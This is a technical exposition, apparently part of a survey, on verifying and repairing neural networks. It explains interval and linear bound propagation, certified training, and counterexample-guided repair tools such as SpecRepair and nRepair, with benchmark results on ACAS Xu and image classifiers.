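A complete verifier with a time limit can return "unknown", like an incomplete one. On the spike network with k = 1000, it would have to return "unknown" if it ran out of time before the first split. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier will always reach an answer if given enough time, but nobody can say in advance how much it will need.

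Timeouts can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the verifier left 2,994 unresolved. On one set of small colour photographs, it proved a standard network robust for 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider network, it proved robustness for 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The share of robust images could therefore be from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider one.

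### Networks that verifiers could handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks, where "solved" includes proofs and counterexamples.

| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved |
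|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |
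| Images (ViT) | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, with step functions | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |

Three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, including property 7 and the four networks for property 1 on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every case on it and only 61.5% of the transformer cases. For ReLU networks, the number of units that remain unstable over the input set matters more. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks to compute the same function with more unstable units. The two leading verifiers still solved all 120 of its cases, which include some unmodified originals, but the third-placed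 PyRAT solved only 78%.

Transformers and step functions cause other problems for verifiers. Vision transformers use the softmax function, which is curved. One lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported that the specification held in all 200 transformer cases, and no other tool found a counterexample. However, α,β-CROWN did not confirm 77 of those answers, and the competition has no independent check of "holds" answers. On the traffic sign networks, which use step functions, all 36 solved cases were violations, and no verifier proved that a specification held.

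The hardest convolutional cases came from Kaulen's benchmark, which contains 60 of the questions described above, chosen so that 30% had timed out at 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 with an average time limit of six minutes.

### First-found and worst counterexamples

A verifier can show that a specification fails by stopping at the first counterexample it finds. Boetius and colleagues call this an early-exit verifier. An optimal verifier instead returns the worst counterexample, the point where s is lowest. The same search can often do either. Boetius and colleagues modified ERAN, a verifier that uses Gurobi, to either stop at the first sufficiently negative value of s or continue to the minimum. To return the minimum, the verifier must also prove that no remaining region contains a lower value.

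Early-exit verifiers are much more widely available. The competition rewards all valid counterexamples equally, so its entrants have no reason to look for the worst one. An early-exit verifier can still approximate the minimum of s by checking the weaker condition s ≥ −c for different values of c. Each run shows whether the minimum is below −c, so ten runs can narrow the interval containing it by a factor of about 1,000 if each run halves the interval. However, each run can be as hard as the original one.

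The choice of verifier affects retraining. Suppose an early-exit verifier returns x = 0.7003 for the original spike network, where t = 0.0007 and f = −0.4. The new constraint is 1 − 0.0007·k ≥ 0, and the smallest change that satisfies it lowers k to about 1,429. The output at x = 0.7 is then still about −0.43, and the network fails everywhere between 0.6997 and 0.7003. An optimal verifier returns x = 0.7, and the same kind of update lowers k to 1,000, which meets the specification. The early-exit verifier needs at least one more round, but the loop does not stop at the faulty network as it might with an attack, because the next run is certain to find another counterexample if it finishes.

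Retraining on a verifier's counterexamples may take infinitely many rounds. Boetius and colleagues prove this with the model θ − x, whose output must not be negative for any x in [0, 1]. Each round of retraining picks the smallest θ that meets this requirement at the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns the points 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2, each round raises θ only to the latest point, so θ never reaches the required value of 1.

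A safety margin on the listed points prevents this failure. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues trained networks to satisfy the condition at each counterexample with a margin of 10⁻⁴. In the example, every round would then raise θ by more than 10⁻⁴, and the loop would end after fewer than 10,000 rounds. The argument extends to a neural network on a bounded input set if every retraining succeeds and the slope of s never exceeds a fixed limit L. Each new counterexample must then be more than 10⁻⁴/L away from all earlier ones, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many such points. However, ordinary retraining does not limit the slope, and with several inputs the number of possible rounds could be enormous. Even so, the experiments revealed no practical obstacle to repair with early-exit verifiers.

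### What a "holds" verdict establishes

When a complete verifier returns "holds", the input set contains no counterexample for the weights it checked, assuming the network computes with real numbers. This guarantee depends on a correct implementation, including the solver's arithmetic. Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed and regularly measured the accumulated rounding error, but its developers state that these precautions do not guarantee soundness.

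## Counterexamples and "unknown" answers from incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the satisfaction function s over a region, as branch and bound does, but may stop without splitting the region. It is sound, but it can return "unknown" no matter how much time it has. In return, it is fast and can handle smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

Suppose retraining has lowered k in the spike network further than necessary, to 400. The lowest output is then 1 − 400·0.001 = 0.6, at x = 0.7, so the specification f(x) ≥ 0 holds comfortably, but the verifier still has to prove it.

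### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method tracks a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, as described in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018).

1. Start with the limits of each input.
2. For a layer of weighted sums with weights W and constants b, turn the limits of the incoming values into midpoints μ and half-widths r. The new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the weights without their signs.
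3. For a layer of ReLUs, apply the ReLU to both limits. This is valid because the function never decreases.
4. Repeat until the output. If the lower limit of s is zero or more, return "holds". Otherwise return "unknown".

The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. When s compares two scores, Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last layer and bound the difference directly, which gives narrower limits than bounding each score separately.

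For x in [0, 1], the outputs of the three units in the spike network lie in [0, 0.301], [0, 0.3] and [0, 0.299]. The sum t is the first output plus the third minus twice the second, so it lies between −2·0.3 = −0.6 and 0.301 + 0.299 = 0.6. The network's output f = 1 − 400·t therefore lies in [−239, 241], and the verifier returns "unknown".

The true range is [0.6, 1]. To reach −239, the first unit would have to output 0.301, which requires x = 1, while the second outputs 0, which requires x ≤ 0.7. No input meets both conditions, but interval arithmetic allows the combination because it treats the three units as if they varied independently, although all depend on the same x.

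### Over-approximation and spurious violations

The interval [−239, 241] is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every output the network can produce and many it cannot. If every value in an over-approximation meets the condition, so does every actual output, and the specification holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this inclusion to justify certificates based on relaxed networks.

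The argument does not work in reverse, because the network may never produce the violating value, in which case the violation is spurious. The value −239 also comes without an input to test. Trying x = 1, where the first and third units reach their upper limits, gives an output of 1. Adding that point to the counterexamples would not affect retraining, because the penalty is zero wherever the network already passes.

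Bounds can prove a violation only if the upper bound on s is negative, in which case every input in the region is a counterexample. For the original network with k = 2000, interval bounds on [0.6999, 0.7001] place f between −1.2 and −0.4, so every input there is a counterexample. Large regions rarely meet this condition because most of their inputs usually pass, so in practice incomplete verifiers rely on an attack to supply counterexamples.

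A "holds" verdict from an incomplete verifier is as strong as one from a complete verifier, because completeness only affects how often a verifier reaches a verdict. Szász and colleagues explain that interval methods need to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up to stay sound.

An "unknown" result provides no guarantee, and the size of the bound is a poor guide to whether the specification holds. The network with k = 400 is safe despite its bound of −239, while the original network is unsafe with an exact minimum of only −1.

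### Splitting the region

Smaller regions usually give narrower intervals. The three units switch on at 0.699, 0.7 and 0.701, so 0.699 and 0.701 are natural places to cut the region.

On [0, 0.699] all three units output zero, so the interval bounds on f are both exactly 1. On [0.699, 0.701] the first unit lies in [0, 0.002], the second lies in [0, 0.001], and the third is zero. So t lies between −0.002 and 0.002 and f between 0.2 and 1.8, which proves the specification on this piece.

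On the remaining piece, [0.701, 1], the network outputs 1 throughout, but interval arithmetic gives [−238.2, 240.2]. All the units are on, so their outputs rise together and cancel in t, but interval arithmetic cannot account for this cancellation. On a piece of width w to the right of 0.701, the lower bound is 1 − 800·w, which is nonnegative only when w is at most 0.00125. Interval arithmetic therefore needs 240 pieces to prove that the output is nonnegative on [0.701, 1].

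A smaller margin makes the proof harder. With k = 1000, where the true minimum is 0, intervals alone cannot complete the proof with any finite number of pieces. Some piece must start at or before 0.7 and extend past it. At its right end the first unit's output exceeds 0.001, while the second unit's lower limit is still zero, so the lower limit of f is negative however short the piece is. A repair that aims for a small positive margin avoids this problem.

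The "or" in property 2 of ACAS Xu can also make splitting necessary. A verifier can prove the property on a region by showing that one of the four other scores is at least as high as the score for "clear of conflict" throughout. However, different scores may be the highest in different parts of the region. Each of the four can then fall below the score for "clear of conflict" somewhere, so even exact bounds on their differences from that score will not prove the property until the verifier separates those parts.

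### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation tracks how values depend on the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN, which places each unit's output between two straight lines and works backwards from the network's output.

1. Find limits l and u for the input z of each unit, going through the layers in order.
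2. If the unit is always off, its output v is 0. If it is always on, v = z. Otherwise use the bounds a·z ≤ v ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), where a can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. Write s as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, replace outputs with positive weights by their lower lines and outputs with negative weights by their upper lines.
4. Replace each z by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the network's inputs remain.
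5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the box by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative.

The gain comes from step 4, where terms that depend on the same value can cancel before the program looks for the minimum. On [0.701, 1] all three units are on, and the substitution gives

f = 1 − 400·(x − 0.699) + 800·(x − 0.7) − 400·(x − 0.701) = 1.

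The x terms cancel exactly, so one piece does the work of 240.

On [0.699, 0.701] only the second unit can switch, and

f ≥ 1 − 400·(x − 0.699) + 800·a·(x − 0.7).

With a = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0.6 for every x, which is the true minimum. With a = 0 or a = 1, its minimum is 0.2, the same as with intervals. Zhang and colleagues choose a = 1 if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here, that means a = 1, which gives 0.2. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound, according to Ladner and colleagues. The proof remains sound because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

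| Range of x | True range of f | Intervals | Best lower bound with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.699 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.699 to 0.701 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.701 to 1 | 1 | −238.2 to 240.2 | 1 |
| 0 to 1, without splitting | 0.6 to 1 | −239 to 241 | −167 |

Linear bounds also fail on the whole input set (last row), where all three units can switch and the gaps between their lines are wide. The best slope for the second unit is 0.3, which gives a lower bound of −167. With a = 0, the bound is 1 − 240·x, which falls to −239 at x = 1. This time the over-approximation gives an input to test, but the network outputs 1 there, so the violation is spurious.

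DeepPoly is a closely related method. The verifier nnenum has added bounds that its developers compare to DeepPoly and CROWN in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For sigmoid and similar curves, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords as the two lines, which increased the running time by only about 20%. CROWN could bound networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

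### Splitting and attacking after an "unknown"

A retraining loop that receives "unknown" can split the region and run the verifier again on each piece. If it splits systematically and, after fixing a unit in one of its two states, handles that state exactly, it becomes branch and bound, which is complete for ReLU networks. The loop can also stop earlier and leave some pieces undecided.

The verifier NNV combines several methods, starting with those that need the least computation. In the 2025 competition, it first ran the network on a fixed number of samples to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it computed a loose over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally used exact analysis where possible.

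A partial proof from an incomplete verifier can also make attacks more effective, because they need to search only the undecided pieces. For example, 1,000 random samples from [0, 1] have about a 45% chance of missing every counterexample in the half-repaired spike network with k ≈ 1,667. Linear bounds prove that f is 1 on [0, 0.699] and [0.701, 1], which leaves a piece 0.002 wide. Counterexamples fill 0.0008 of that width, or 40%, so ten random samples from this piece all miss with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

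CORA, another entrant, similarly narrows the search by repeatedly enclosing the inputs that might still be unsafe. If an attack on the remaining pieces finds no counterexample, those pieces stay undecided, but the proofs for the other pieces remain valid for the current weights.

### Training on the bound itself

The loop can also retrain the network to improve the bound. Interval and linear bounds are formulas in the weights, so a training program can compute their gradients. Let s_low be the verifier's lower bound on s over a region. The penalty for a listed counterexample, μ · max(0, −s), then becomes

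μ · max(0, −s_low).

When this penalty is zero, the bound proves the specification on the whole region, and no list of counterexamples is needed in the loop. This approach is called certified training. The bound may overestimate the worst loss in a region, whereas an attack may underestimate it.

Gowal and colleagues applied this to image classifiers. They calculated the loss as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. They started with ordinary training and gradually added this loss while increasing the size of the box around each image from zero. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

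Intervals are usually very loose on ordinary networks, but training a network on them makes them tighter. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues on colour photographs, intervals alone proved 31.6% of the test images robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255. A mixed-integer solver, which needs far more computation, raised this to only 32.0%. The difference was larger for changes of up to 2/255, where intervals proved 44.1% and the solver 50.0%.

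Tighter bounds often work worse in training than looser ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* attributes this to earlier findings that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. Most leading methods therefore use intervals, and reduce the intervals' effect by combining them with attacks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compares several of these methods. SABR runs an attack and then computes intervals only for a small box around the point it finds. MTL-IBP adds the attack loss and the interval loss in a fixed proportion.

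These mixed losses are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not certify the network. The researchers obtain their certificates by running a verifier on the trained network.

### The cost in accuracy

Certified training can change a network far more than the specification requires. Suppose again that retraining may change only k in the spike network and should keep it as close as possible to 2,000. The specification allows k = 1,000. But interval analysis over [0, 1] gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.6·k, so certifying the network requires reducing k to about 1.67. The output then never falls below 0.998, which means almost the entire dip is gone. If the original task needed a dip of that shape, the network can no longer perform it.

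Better bounds reduce the damage. With the region split into three pieces and the best linear bounds, the condition becomes 1 − 0.001·k ≥ 0, which allows k = 1,000. In a real network, unlike in this example, training can also change other weights to make the intervals tighter.

The loss of accuracy is still considerable in experiments. The table gives the share of unaltered test images that each network classifies correctly. The figures for ordinary training come from Mao and colleagues, and the others come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, whose method, AD-CERT, combines intervals with guidance from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. All the networks have the same type of seven-layer architecture.

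| Images and largest pixel change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AD-CERT | Proved robust after AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2/255 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 | 91.3% | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet photographs, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

Part of the loss comes from making the network robust at all, since adversarial training also lowers accuracy. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and AD-CERT lowers it by another 20. With changes of up to 2/255, most of the loss comes from AD-CERT, at 9.5 points compared with 2.6 for adversarial training.

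In return, the network becomes much easier to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared a certified network with its adversarially trained teacher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The teacher classified 88.2% of the images correctly when they were unaltered and 73.3% under AutoAttack. Yet with up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier proved only 1.2% of the first 500 images robust. The certified network classified 81.6% of the unaltered images correctly, but the verifier proved 64.4% of the same 500 images robust. Many of the images left undecided for the teacher may also be robust, but the verifier's results don't show which ones.

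How much accuracy a network loses depends on the settings as well as the method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tried 300 configurations of each method per benchmark and compared the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that older methods were better than their published results suggested, and that progress at larger pixel changes had been slight since interval training began. Similarly, Mao and colleagues found that for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval training reached a certified accuracy of 35.3% and the best of the newer methods reached 35.4%.

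Published figures may also be too favourable. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. Choosing settings on separate images gave worse trade-offs in every comparison.

All these experiments use small boxes around thousands of images. A specification such as property 2 covers one large region, where unsplit intervals are likely to be much looser. But it also constrains the network on only part of its input space. The image results therefore do not show how much accuracy an ACAS Xu network would lose if it were retrained with bounds instead of counterexamples.

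## Attack-only, verifier-only and mixed loops compared

A retraining loop can take its counterexamples from an attack, from a verifier, or from both, using the attack until it finds nothing more and then the verifier. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers built tools of all three kinds, and one evaluation ran four of them on the same networks. The tools also change the weights in different ways, so their results depend on more than the source of the counterexamples.

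### DL2: training against an attack

DL2 turns a specification written as a logical formula into a loss that is zero exactly when the formula holds. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, build this loss from the parts of the formula. An inequality a ≤ b contributes max(a − b, 0). The loss adds parts joined by "and" and multiplies parts joined by "or", because a product is zero as soon as one factor is. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, which forbids the score y₁ for "clear of conflict" from being the highest, the loss is

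max(y₁ − y₂, 0) · max(y₁ − y₃, 0) · max(y₁ − y₄, 0) · max(y₁ − y₅, 0).

DL2 extends adversarial training to general specifications. In each training step, it takes a batch of training inputs, runs PGD to look for a violation in the region around each one, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the points PGD finds. It also trains on an ordinary loss to keep the network accurate. DL2 keeps no list of old counterexamples, and it stops after a fixed number of passes through the data, even if violations remain.

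Multiplying the differences gives a weak gradient when the violation is small. If y₁ exceeds each of the other scores by 0.1, the product is 0.0001 and its slope in y₁ is 0.004. The penalty max(0, −s) would be 0.1 with a slope of 1, which gives a much stronger gradient for removing a small remaining violation.

Fischer and colleagues report constraint accuracy, the share of test cases where the network met the constraint. For robustness on handwritten digits, training with DL2 raised it from 0% to 99.96% and left ordinary accuracy at 99.6%. For a limit on how fast the outputs may change, constraint accuracy reached 100% on the digits. On pictures of clothing, the same limit reduced ordinary accuracy from 92.8% to 81.1%. A score of 100% means that the test found no violation, but DL2 does not prove that none exists. Constraints of this kind made each pass through the data take roughly ten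 times as long.

### Minimal modification and nRepair: verifying after every change

Minimal modification looks for the smallest change to the weights that corrects the network on every listed counterexample. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) restricts the change to one layer. For a known input, the values entering this layer are fixed, so the network's output depends only on the weight changes. That function is a small ReLU network whose inputs are the changes. A verifier can therefore check whether any changes of size at most δ correct all the listed points, and a binary search over δ finds the smallest size that works. If only the output layer may change and δ limits the largest change to any weight, the problem is a linear program.

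After each modification, the verifier Marabou checks the whole specification and adds any new counterexample to the list. Goldberger and colleagues tried this on one faulty ACAS Xu network. The first two modifications each changed one weight, and the third changed two. The team stopped the program after several days, while Marabou was still checking the third modification. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extended the method to changes in several layers.

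A small change to the weights can change the function a lot. The output layer of the spike network has the weights −2000, 4000 and −2000. At the counterexample x = 0.7, only the first unit's output is above zero, so the smallest correction raises the first weight to −1000. The specification then holds on all of [0, 1]. But the three terms no longer cancel to the right of the spike, and the output climbs from 3 at x = 0.701 to 302 at x = 1, where it was 1 before the correction. A training loss that compares new outputs with old ones would penalise this drift, but minimal modification uses no training data.

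Goldberger and colleagues measured this kind of damage in another experiment. They took a digit classifier with 100 watermarks, which are secret inputs that its owner trained it to label in an unexpected way, and computed the smallest change to the output layer that altered the chosen labels. When they limited the largest change to any weight, altering one label reduced average accuracy from 97% to 87%, and altering five reduced it to 59%. Minimising the sum of the changes did less harm, leaving average accuracy at 94% after one label and 86% after five, although in the worst case altering a single label lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points. Watermarks are deliberately odd inputs, so correcting ordinary counterexamples may reduce accuracy less.

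nRepair changes the network only in the parts of the input set where it cannot prove the specification. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, describe the following procedure.

1. Try to prove the specification on a region with DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds.
2. If the proof fails, split the region in two and repeat for each half.
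3. When a region cannot be split further, use a mixed-integer solver to find a counterexample in it.
4. Make a copy of the network for this region. Find the unit whose output has the steepest effect on the violation, and replace that output with a constant that reduces the violation.
5. Run the verifier on the copy and go back to step 4 if the proof fails, up to a limit on the number of changed units.

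nRepair produces the original network, several altered copies, and a gate that sends each input to the copy for its region. Each of the 36 ACAS Xu tasks needed between 2 and 22 copies. On average, nRepair repaired 98.5% of the regions in a task, but it left at least one region unrepaired in four tasks. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls into such a region. Verification took 99.98% of the running time on ACAS Xu.

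### SpecRepair: searching first and verifying last

SpecRepair calls its verifier, ERAN, only after the fast global search finds no more counterexamples, and it goes back to retraining if ERAN finds one. In each round, the search supplies one counterexample for every violated property. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that running each search on to the lowest value, instead of stopping at the first negative one, led to more successful repairs.

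SpecRepair adds a penalty μ·max(0, −s) to the training loss for each listed point. Each point has its own weight μ, which starts at 1 and doubles only if that point still fails after a training run.

The spike network shows why the doubling is necessary. With the training loss (k − 2000)² and a counterexample at x = 0.7, the total is

(k − 2000)² + μ·max(0, 0.001·k − 1).

With μ = 1, the best k is 1,999.9995, so the network has barely changed. After 20 doublings, μ is about a million and the best k is about 1,476, but the point still fails. The next doubling brings the best k to exactly 1,000, and the point passes. Larger values of μ would leave k there, because the penalty is zero when k is 1,000 or less. The number of doublings depends on the units of the training loss and of s, but for a loss of this form some finite μ is always enough.

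### Four tools on the same tasks

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues ran all four tools in 2021 and used ERAN to check every repaired network, including those from DL2. Of the 36 ACAS Xu tasks, 33 concerned property 2 on different networks. The other three concerned property 7, property 8 and a combination of five properties. Each image task required the network to give the same answer when the pixels of one image changed by up to 0.03.

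| Task | Tool | Repaired | Failed | Unknown | Timed out | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 9.6 min |
| ACAS Xu | nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| ACAS Xu | DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 3.0 h |
| ACAS Xu | Minimal modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | – | 3.0 h |
| Digits (MNIST) | SpecRepair | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.0% | 2.7 min |
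| Digits (MNIST) | nRepair | 84 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 97.3% | 36 s |
| Digits (MNIST) | DL2 | 10 | 82 | 0 | 8 | 91.9% | 5.2 h |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | SpecRepair | 88 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 69.6% | 1.2 h |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | DL2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.8% | 7.4 h |

The published caption gives 35 ACAS Xu tasks, which matches the row for minimal modification, but the other three rows each add up to 36. Accuracy on ACAS Xu is the share of uniformly sampled inputs on which the repaired network gave the same advice as the original. nRepair could not handle the convolutional network for photographs.

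On ACAS Xu, DL2 finished every run and produced 36 networks, 33 of which violated their specifications. Nothing in its training procedure distinguished these from the three that met them. The result was reversed on the photographs, where DL2 repaired all 100 cases and SpecRepair repaired 88. A loop that uses only an attack can therefore produce a network that meets the specification, but here ERAN provided the proof.

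The digit tasks also involved small boxes around images, but DL2 repaired only 10 of them, so the kind of specification does not explain the difference. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suspect that DL2's search performed poorly on the digit classifier, which had already undergone robust training.

SpecRepair repaired 28 of the 33 ACAS Xu property 2 cases, and nRepair repaired 29. Both succeeded on 24 cases, SpecRepair alone on four and nRepair alone on five, so together they covered all 33. Neither repaired property 7, property 8 or the combined specification.

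### Differences due to the retraining method

SpecRepair and nRepair differed most in how well they preserved the original network. After repair, the scores differed from the original ones by 0.1 on average with SpecRepair and typically by almost 2,000 with nRepair. The source of the counterexamples is very unlikely to be the cause, because SpecRepair trains the network to reproduce its old scores, while nRepair fixes the outputs of some units at constant values and does nothing to preserve the scores.

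Dong and colleagues reported that their repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5% of inputs, while Bauer-Marquart and colleagues later measured 87.6%. The two figures measure different things, because Dong and colleagues drew their test inputs from inside the specified region and left out those on which the original network failed, whereas Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly.

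DL2's poor results on ACAS Xu may also have more to do with training than with PGD. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues blame its built-in cross-entropy loss, which rewards the right choice of advice rather than the right scores, and its lack of a stopping rule other than a large, fixed number of iterations. But when they replaced the loss with one suited to the task, DL2 repaired nothing. Its product loss also has a small slope near the boundary, which could be another cause, but nobody tested this. The fixed number of iterations also explains much of DL2's running time.

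For minimal modification, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the time Marabou takes to compute new weights. The unfinished run by Goldberger and colleagues suggests that checking the modified network can be just as slow. On the image tasks, Marabou produced no counterexamples because of a fault, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues left it out and reported the error to its developers.

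Retraining could also correct several images at once. SpecRepair repaired all ten groups of 10 digit images and three of the four groups of 25, whereas nRepair failed on every group. On the photographs, continued training may have improved the networks, because the original classifier's accuracy of 58.6% was lower than the median after repair by either tool.

### Counterexample sources under the same retraining method

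In 2023, Boetius and colleagues isolated the effect of the counterexample source by keeping SpecRepair's retraining step and comparing the first counterexamples that ERAN found with the worst ones. Their tests included 34 repairs of ACAS Xu networks and 50 of a digit classifier.

The worst counterexamples usually led to a repair in fewer rounds, as the theory suggests. But finding them took so long that the loop that used the first counterexamples found finished sooner in most cases. On two sets of smaller networks, the total times mostly differed by less than 30 seconds.

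They then added PGD to the digit repairs and called the verifier only when PGD found nothing. The attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier in first-found mode, and some of its counterexamples were worse violations. PGD can therefore provide part of the benefit of worst counterexamples in much less time, and it shortened many of the repairs considerably.

The verifier often found more counterexamples after PGD had stopped finding any, and the loop then needed several more rounds. In each of those cases, a loop using only PGD would have stopped with a network that still violated its specification. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had reported that SpecRepair typically needs the verifier only once. They used a global optimiser and mostly different networks, so the number of extra rounds probably depends on both the attack and the network.

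For some models the loop is unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues repaired 100 linear regression models that predict the position of a record in a database. Each model has one input, so its worst error over an interval lies at one of the two ends. Two constraints per property therefore express the whole specification, and a standard quadratic programming solver finds the best repair directly. With the tighter of two error limits, 72% of the models met the specification after this direct repair, compared with 58% after SpecRepair. The solver finds a repair whenever one exists, so the remaining 28% could not meet the limit. SpecRepair failed on 14% of the models even though a repair existed, so a loop's failure does not prove that the specification is impossible to meet.

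The timings in these experiments are out of date because they come from ERAN, and newer verifiers solved every ACAS Xu case in the 2026 competition. Some of the timeouts and "unknown" results from 2021 might disappear with a current verifier. The order of the searches is less dated. Verifiers such as NNV sample before they attempt a proof, so even a loop that calls only a verifier may be a mixed loop in practice.

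### Retraining from scratch on a verifier's counterexamples

*Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, 2024) uses a verifier-only loop that trains a new network from random weights in every round, on a growing data set. The networks rate how appropriate eight household tasks are for a robot, based on 28 inputs such as the distance to the nearest child. One property requires them to rate mopping the floor as the least appropriate task whenever a child is within 0.6 metres.

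After each training run, a mixed-integer solver looks for up to 50 counterexamples. The loop corrects each one by replacing the network's output with the closest output that satisfies the property. For example, if a property requires an output of at most 0 and the network returns 10, the corrected value is 0. The loop then samples 20 more points around each corrected example and keeps those that also satisfy the property. Each round adds at most 1,050 examples.

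For the mopping property, all 15 combinations of network size and learning rate produced a certified network, taking 16 to 65 rounds and 14 minutes to two and a half hours. Test error rose slightly, from 0.059–0.066 to 0.061–0.067. Part of any increase is unavoidable, because 1.5% of the original data violate the property.

A second property requires that the network never rate mopping near a person higher than mopping near an animal. Most combinations satisfied it within 11 rounds. One took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its test error rose from 0.06 to 0.161.

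In that longest run, training took 51,005 seconds and verification only 91, so replacing the verifier with a faster attack would have saved almost no time. The networks were small, with between 54 and 100 hidden units, and the loop trained each one from scratch. For the largest network with one of the learning rates, however, verification took almost two thirds of the time for the mopping property. An attack is most useful as a first search when verification takes most of the time, as in this case and in nRepair's loop.

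Zavatteri and colleagues argue that their loop ends with high probability, because learning theory shows that a finite number of examples is enough to learn a suitable function. Such results usually guarantee a low error rate on inputs drawn at random, but a network that meets this guarantee can still have counterexamples. The argument therefore does not settle the question of termination that Boetius and colleagues left open.

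### Controllers trained against attacks and verified afterwards

Some recent work trains controllers entirely against attacks and runs the verifier only at the end. A controller reads the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action that should bring the system to a goal state. To prove that the system gets there, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If V shrinks by at least a fixed proportion κ at every step, the system approaches the goal.

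Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and V together. They choose a box of states and claim convergence only from those states in the box where V is below a threshold ρ. Write x′ for the state that follows x. For every x in the box, at least one of two conditions must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the claim does not cover x.
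- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and x′ is still in the box.

In a simple example, a point in the square [−1, 1]² moves a tenth of the way to the centre in each step, and V is its squared distance from the centre. Each step multiplies V by 0.9² = 0.81. With κ = 0.1, the condition requires a factor of at most 0.9, so it holds on the whole square. Earlier methods would have certified only the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of the square's area.

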